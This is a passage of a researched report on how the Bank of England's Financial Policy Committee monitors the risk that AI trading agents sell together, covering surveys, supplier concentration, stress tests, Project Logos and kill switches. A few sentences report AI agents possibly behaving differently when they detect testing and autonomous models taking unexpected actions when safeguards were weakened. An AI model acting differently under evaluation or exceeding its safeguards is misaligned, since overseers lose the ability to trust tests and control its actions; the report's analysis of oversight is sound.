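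Limits on autonomy might not prevent correlated selling either. The portfolio insurers of 1987 followed predefined rules. In the full survey, 46% of firms had agents that could act within such rules, though the figure covers all kinds of work. Similar models and automatic selling create different risks. If firms share a model but people approve each trade, the firms may build the same positions and then sell them at different times. If their models differ but all sell automatically when prices fall, the firms may start with different positions and still sell together. The danger is greatest when firms use similar models and sell automatically.

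### Dependence on the same suppliers

Firms increasingly rely on outside suppliers for their most important AI. DIGIT reported that in 2026 third parties provided 53% of the systems that firms classed as highly material, up from 35% in 2024. The three largest providers accounted for 79% of the reported relationships for cloud services and computing power.

Two firms can rent computers from one company and run entirely different software on them, so that 79% does not measure how many firms use the same models. It is a better indication of how many might suffer from the same outage than of how many might make the same trade. In 2024, the three largest suppliers accounted for 44% of third-party models, up from 18% in 2022. The closest earlier comparison for the 79% is the top three cloud providers' 73% share in 2024, reported in Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*.

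Many firms would struggle to find out how similar their suppliers' models are. Only 24% said they had a deep understanding of the third-party systems they used, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about safety, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Such a firm could choose a different supplier from its rivals and still not know whether this made it less exposed to the same mistakes.

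### What trading firms and traders say

凤凰网, citing a Financial Times report of 13 November 2026, said that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI decide on trades by itself. Because these firms trade so much, their caution probably matters more than that of an average respondent to the Bank's survey.

Traders interviewed in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) thought that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while. They have an interest in that conclusion, but it fits a separate industry survey. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that nearly half the firms surveyed had generative AI in production, although its autonomy remained limited.

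The trend is less reassuring. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) reported in July that major American banks had begun to give agents jobs in trading and in treasury, the department that manages a bank's own cash and funding. In *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading* (Lyudvig, 2026), Alex Voitenok, deputy chief investment officer of the fund manager Acadian, discussed how AI-driven execution works with human oversight. Execution means carrying out an order after someone has decided to trade. A program that did only this helped cause the crash of May 2010.

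People can also trade alike because they take the same AI's advice. Hansen and Lee cite research by Qiang Cheng and colleagues, who used ChatGPT outages to find that investors relied on it enough to affect both their trading and market outcomes. Requiring a person to approve every trade would slow a wave of selling, but it would not make the decisions independent if the approvers had all consulted the same model.

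## How does the Financial Policy Committee watch for this risk, and is it enough?

The FPC monitors AI in markets mainly through a survey, conversations with firms and ordinary market data. These sources would probably show if many trading firms began handing decisions to AI. They are much less useful for showing whether different firms' AI would make the same trades, and Breeden's warning depends on that similarity.

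### The monitoring plan

The FPC published its plan in April 2025. The Bank of England listed four sources of information on AI in markets that it currently uses (the first four rows of the table) and several it might add, including the last two rows. It did not set out each source's strengths and limits, but most of these strengths and limits follow from how the Bank gathers the information.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
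|---|---|---|
| AI survey, every two years | How many firms use AI in trading decisions | Whether two firms' models would make the same trade |
| Talks with traders and supervised firms | New strategies and plans, soon after they appear | Similarities between firms that neither firm knows about |
| Market data on volatility and positions | That many funds hold or are selling the same asset | Why they hold it or are selling |
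| Outside research | How models behave under controlled conditions | How real firms instruct and limit their models |
| Incident reports (possible) | Malfunctions and near misses | Correlated selling in which every model worked as intended |
| System-wide exercises (possible) | How firms' responses to a shock affect one another | Behaviour that firms cannot predict in their own AI |

Two years is a long gap between surveys. The length of task that AI can complete would grow 64-fold in that time if it doubled every four months, the rate Breeden cited for 2024. The Bank partly makes up for the gap by talking to firms between surveys. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, Breeden said these talks were particularly meant to reach firms that the Bank does not regulate. This matters because those firms include hedge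 funds.

Such conversations produced some of the most useful evidence in the April 2025 report. High-frequency traders and hedge funds that trade by computer told the Bank that they mostly built their own models, so figures on outside suppliers are little help in judging how similar those models are. They also said that no single technique generally beat the others, including older ones. For now, this counts against Hall's idea that firms will converge on one best design, although the Bank thought these firms might use more neural networks in the longer term.

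Market data can clearly show correlated selling without showing its cause. After war broke out in the Middle East in early 2026, some hedge funds abandoned positions they shared. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports that hedge funds' net borrowing against British government bonds fell by £19bn, or 21%, to £74bn. The FPC could see that a few funds with similar strategies did much of this borrowing. It did not attribute the selling to AI, and the war was reason enough to sell. But the borrowing figures would have looked the same if several of the funds had been following the same AI model.

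The Bank could identify AI as the cause only if it knew which model informed each trade and what the firm would have done without it. The FPC acknowledged part of this problem in 2025, when it noted that firms use AI inside their own processes, so the effects may not be immediately apparent in the market data it normally studies.

### A stress test in which firms react to each other

The Bank's system-wide exploratory scenario comes closer to the problem. An ordinary bank stress test asks whether each bank could survive a given shock. This exercise also asks how the firms' responses would affect one another. The Bank ran the first one in 2023 and 2024, with about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms:

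1. The Bank described an imaginary ten-day shock, with sharp moves in interest rates and asset prices and the failure of a hedge fund.
2. Each firm worked out its losses and the extra security its lenders would demand. It then told the Bank what it would sell, what it would try to borrow and how it expected others to behave.
3. The Bank compared the answers. It looked for assets that many firms planned to sell, and for loans that funds were counting on but banks intended to refuse.
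4. In the second round, the Bank revised the scenario to reflect these answers and asked the firms what they would do now.
5. The Bank combined the replies with its own modelling to judge the effect on each market.

The final report, published in November 2024, found that banks would lend less in the shock than many funds expected, and that selling could make sterling corporate bonds very hard to trade. No firm could have discovered either problem by examining only its own position.

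Two rounds of forced selling capture most of the price fall when the feedback loop is weak, but a much smaller share when it is strong. In the earlier example of leveraged funds, they account for about 1.7 percentage points of the 1.9% total fall for the group with £10bn of the asset, and about 2.6 points of the roughly 4% fall for the group with £18bn. The Bank can estimate the later rounds itself, but only by assuming that firms would keep behaving as they had said they would.

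Adapting the exercise to AI would require a new method as well as a new scenario. In the first exercise, people described what they would do. A manager may not be able to predict what an AI agent would do, so the firm would have to run the agent on the scenario and report its trades. The agent would need realistic news and prices through the day, rather than a summary of each day's moves. The Bank could then run hundreds of rounds instead of two, and repeat the exercise with slightly different news to find out whether the agents all changed their decisions at the same point.

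Even so, agents might behave differently if they could tell they were being tested, as Breeden warned in Sintra. Firms might also replace an agent soon after testing it, and they would be reluctant to hand over software that contained their trading strategies.

The FPC has said only that future exercises "might" explore AI. The one under way in March 2026 covers private markets, such as loans to companies not listed on a stock exchange. These assets are rarely traded, so the exercise is unlikely to reveal much about trading agents. The Bank was also developing "desktop" versions, in which its staff work through a system-wide shock themselves. These may be quicker, but staff would have to assume how an AI agent would respond, which is what they most need to find out.

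### Project Logos and the AI Consortium

With a simulation, firms don't need to hand over their agents. In June 2026 the BIS announced that it is building one with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, for the experiments that Breeden mentioned in Sintra. According to the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), language models will act as portfolio managers in an artificial market, alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers will compare how the two kinds of manager divide their money between assets, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less correlated.

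Logos addresses the least supported claim in Breeden's Hong Kong argument, that sharing a model leads to making the same trades. The researchers could give ten managers the same model and vary only their instructions, then give them different models and the same instructions. Central banks could also reuse the simulation, which matters when models go out of date within months.

The result of the comparison with rule-based managers will depend on the rules the researchers choose. The same language models will seem varied if every rule-based manager buys whatever rose last month, and uniform if those managers follow ten very different rules. Neither result would show whether AI makes markets more correlated than human managers do. Unless the simulated managers can borrow and face demands for repayment, the simulation will show crowding but not fire sales.

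The project had not reported results when the BIS last updated its page on 4 June 2026, and Business Quarter still described it as work in progress in late November.

The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority also set up the AI Consortium in May 2025 to bring together regulators, firms and outside experts. One of its four strands covers "AI accelerated contagion in financial markets", where AI speeds up the spread of trouble from one firm or market to another, and another covers dependence on a few model suppliers. Breeden told Parliament that the consortium would publish a report on both during 2026. The consortium's members know how firms use AI, which the designers of a simulation have to guess. But each firm can describe only its own models, and has commercial reasons not to do so in detail.

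### The "wait and see" dispute

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee accused the Bank, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It said the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority "must conduct AI-specific stress testing" to prepare firms for market shocks driven by AI.

Breeden rejected the charge in her letter of 1 April. She pointed to the surveys, the consortium, meetings with firms and the Bank's 2023 principles on managing the risks of models, which it wrote with AI partly in mind. She agreed that stress tests were valuable and described three kinds of work:

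- The Bank was developing scenarios for how investment in AI and its adoption might affect the economy and the main financial markets. These would feed into its wider stress tests.
- It was adding AI to its tests of how firms cope with cyber-attacks and technical failures.
- It was working with other countries' authorities on simulations of when trading agents might herd.

Only the simulations address Breeden's warning about trading, and they will not test any real firm's readiness. The scenarios deal largely with other dangers, such as a collapse in AI companies' share prices, which could happen even if no trading firm used AI. So the Bank has accepted the committee's reasoning but, at least on trading, has not yet done what the committee asked for.

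There is a reasonable case for this, because so few firms let agents trade that a full stress test in 2026 would have had little to examine, and firms would mostly have had to guess how systems they did not own would behave. But such exercises are slow, which is a reason to start earlier. The first system-wide scenario took about 17 months from launch to final report, and the FPC thinks AI use could increase rapidly. If the Bank waits until agents are trading widely, it may not have results until well after the danger has arrived.

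The committee's criticism is therefore unfair to the Bank's research but more accurate about its policy. Breeden wrote that the Bank "will not hesitate to act when justified", but she did not say what would justify action.

### How the FPC's view changed in 2026

At its March meeting, the FPC found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI for core trading and investment. It said this was because firms thought the systems were too hard to interpret and predict for the gains to be worth the risk. This caution could disappear quickly if the technology improved. The FPC also said it had assessed whether it had the data to monitor these risks often enough, but the published record does not include its conclusion.

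The committee argued for intervention mainly because a firm deciding whether to use AI agents may ignore the costs to everyone else. In the earlier example, suppose one fund holds £100m of the £10bn. After the first 1% fall, it has to sell £9m, which lowers the price by a further 0.005%. The fund loses about £4,500 on what it still holds, while the other funds lose about £490,000 in total. It therefore has almost no financial reason to hold back, however good its risk management. The committee asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to study agents in payments and financial markets with such costs in mind.

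By the summer, the FPC's attention had moved towards cyber-attacks. The trade body UK Finance (2026) said the July *Financial Stability Report* gave more prominence to cyber risk from the most advanced AI. In September the committee discussed incidents during tests of AI models. It said these showed that increasingly autonomous models could take unexpected actions when safeguards were weakened (Financial News, *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?*, 2026).

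In November the Bank of England extended the point to groups of agents, which are more directly relevant to markets. It still judged, as it had in the spring, that the most important uses of agents were limited. It had become more concerned because it had seen agents misbehave elsewhere, not because it had seen them disrupt a market. Those incidents are good evidence that agents can be hard to control, but they provide little evidence about whether agents from different firms would sell together.

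### Possible safeguards

Breeden's question about market-wide safeguards led to headlines such as Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). A kill switch turns off a particular system, unlike a circuit breaker, which pauses trading for everyone. In September the Bank's Governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch before regulation was ready (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

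A pause in trading gives people time to find out why prices are falling and gives buyers time to return. It works best on an exchange, which can stop all trading in a share. British government bonds and currencies trade largely through dealers, so no single venue can halt the whole market. A pause in one market can also disrupt others, as it did when the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted sterling futures in 2016. And if agents learn the price at which trading will stop, they may rush to sell before the market reaches it.

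British rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once. This would stop a malfunctioning agent from sending more orders, but the firm would still have to manage whatever the agent had bought. If many firms turned off their agents together, they would remove buyers as well as sellers. A kill switch is therefore better suited to one faulty agent than to many working agents that are all selling.

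Another possibility is to change the agents' goals. Breeden's letter suggested research into how their objective functions could take account of public policy. In principle, a firm could train an agent to maximise its profit minus a penalty for selling into a falling market. The fund in the example above would then bear some of the £490,000 that its sales cost others.

But someone would have to set the size of the penalty, and a firm that adopted it alone would lose money to rivals that sold first. A regulator would therefore need to check that every firm had adopted it. Checking is especially hard with language models, because their goals come from their training and instructions rather than from one formula that an inspector could read. A common penalty could also make agents more alike. If it led them all to stop trading at the same point, it would prevent a wave of selling but leave the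 market short of buyers.

Limits on borrowing can reduce the risk even if regulators don't know why firms trade alike. In the formula for the fire-sale loop, lower leverage reduces k whether the funds share an AI model, a research paper or a hunch. The FPC said in 2025 that it might have to adjust its existing work on leverage outside banks if AI made markets much more correlated. The Bank has explored setting a minimum "haircut" on loans secured against government bonds, which would require lenders to lend less than the bonds are worth. With a haircut of 2%, a fund could borrow at most £98 against £100 of bonds, so its leverage on them could not exceed 50.

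Funds that borrow less also buy fewer bonds, which could make government borrowing more expensive and trading harder on ordinary days. Many hedge funds are based abroad, so British regulators may have to act through the banks that lend to them.

Financial News reported, however, that proposed reforms to banks' own leverage rules could increase the leverage capacity of British banks with large trading businesses by about 5%. The FPC judged that this could raise hedge funds' leverage in the stock market and make sharp falls in share prices more likely. HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), a letter of 28 October, thanked the committee for its work on AI and market stability and asked it to deliver its capital and leverage reforms as quickly as possible. The reforms may be worthwhile for other reasons, but they would weaken the safeguard that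 depends least on understanding AI.

Rules for model suppliers would address an earlier step in Breeden's chain. Since November 2024, regulators have had rules for "critical third parties", outside companies whose failure could threaten the financial system. The Treasury decides which companies the rules cover, but it had not chosen any by the time of Breeden's letter. The Treasury Committee wanted it to include the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

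These rules are meant for failures and disruptions, and a supplier has not failed if its model works perfectly and gives a hundred funds the same advice. The FPC recognised that reliance on common models might require "different forms of oversight", but it did not say what they would be. A cap on a supplier's market share would not address firms that build their own models, or rival models that make the same mistakes.

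Other work under way deals with individual agents. The Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework covering agents' identity, the authority customers delegate to them, accountability and how transactions are executed, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The international Financial Stability Board has drawn up 12 practices for responsible use of AI, including testing and incident management. Both should make it easier to trace a trade to an agent and the firm responsible for it.

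### No published threshold for action

The April 2025 plan, Breeden's letter and the March 2026 record do not give a threshold at which the FPC would act, such as a share of trading by autonomous agents or a level of correlation between firms' positions. In mortgage lending, by contrast, the FPC limits loans that are large relative to the borrower's income to 15% of new mortgages. That share was 11.5% at the end of 2025, so anyone can see how close lenders are to the limit.

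The FPC cannot yet set a similar limit for AI, because it has no regular measure of how alike firms' models are. A limit on the share of trading by AI agents would be easier to define, but it could restrict a varied and harmless group of agents while allowing a smaller group that all used the same model and borrowed heavily. The FPC could still say which findings would lead it to run a stress test or consult on new rules. That would leave it free to use its judgement and give Parliament a way to tell whether it was acting too late.
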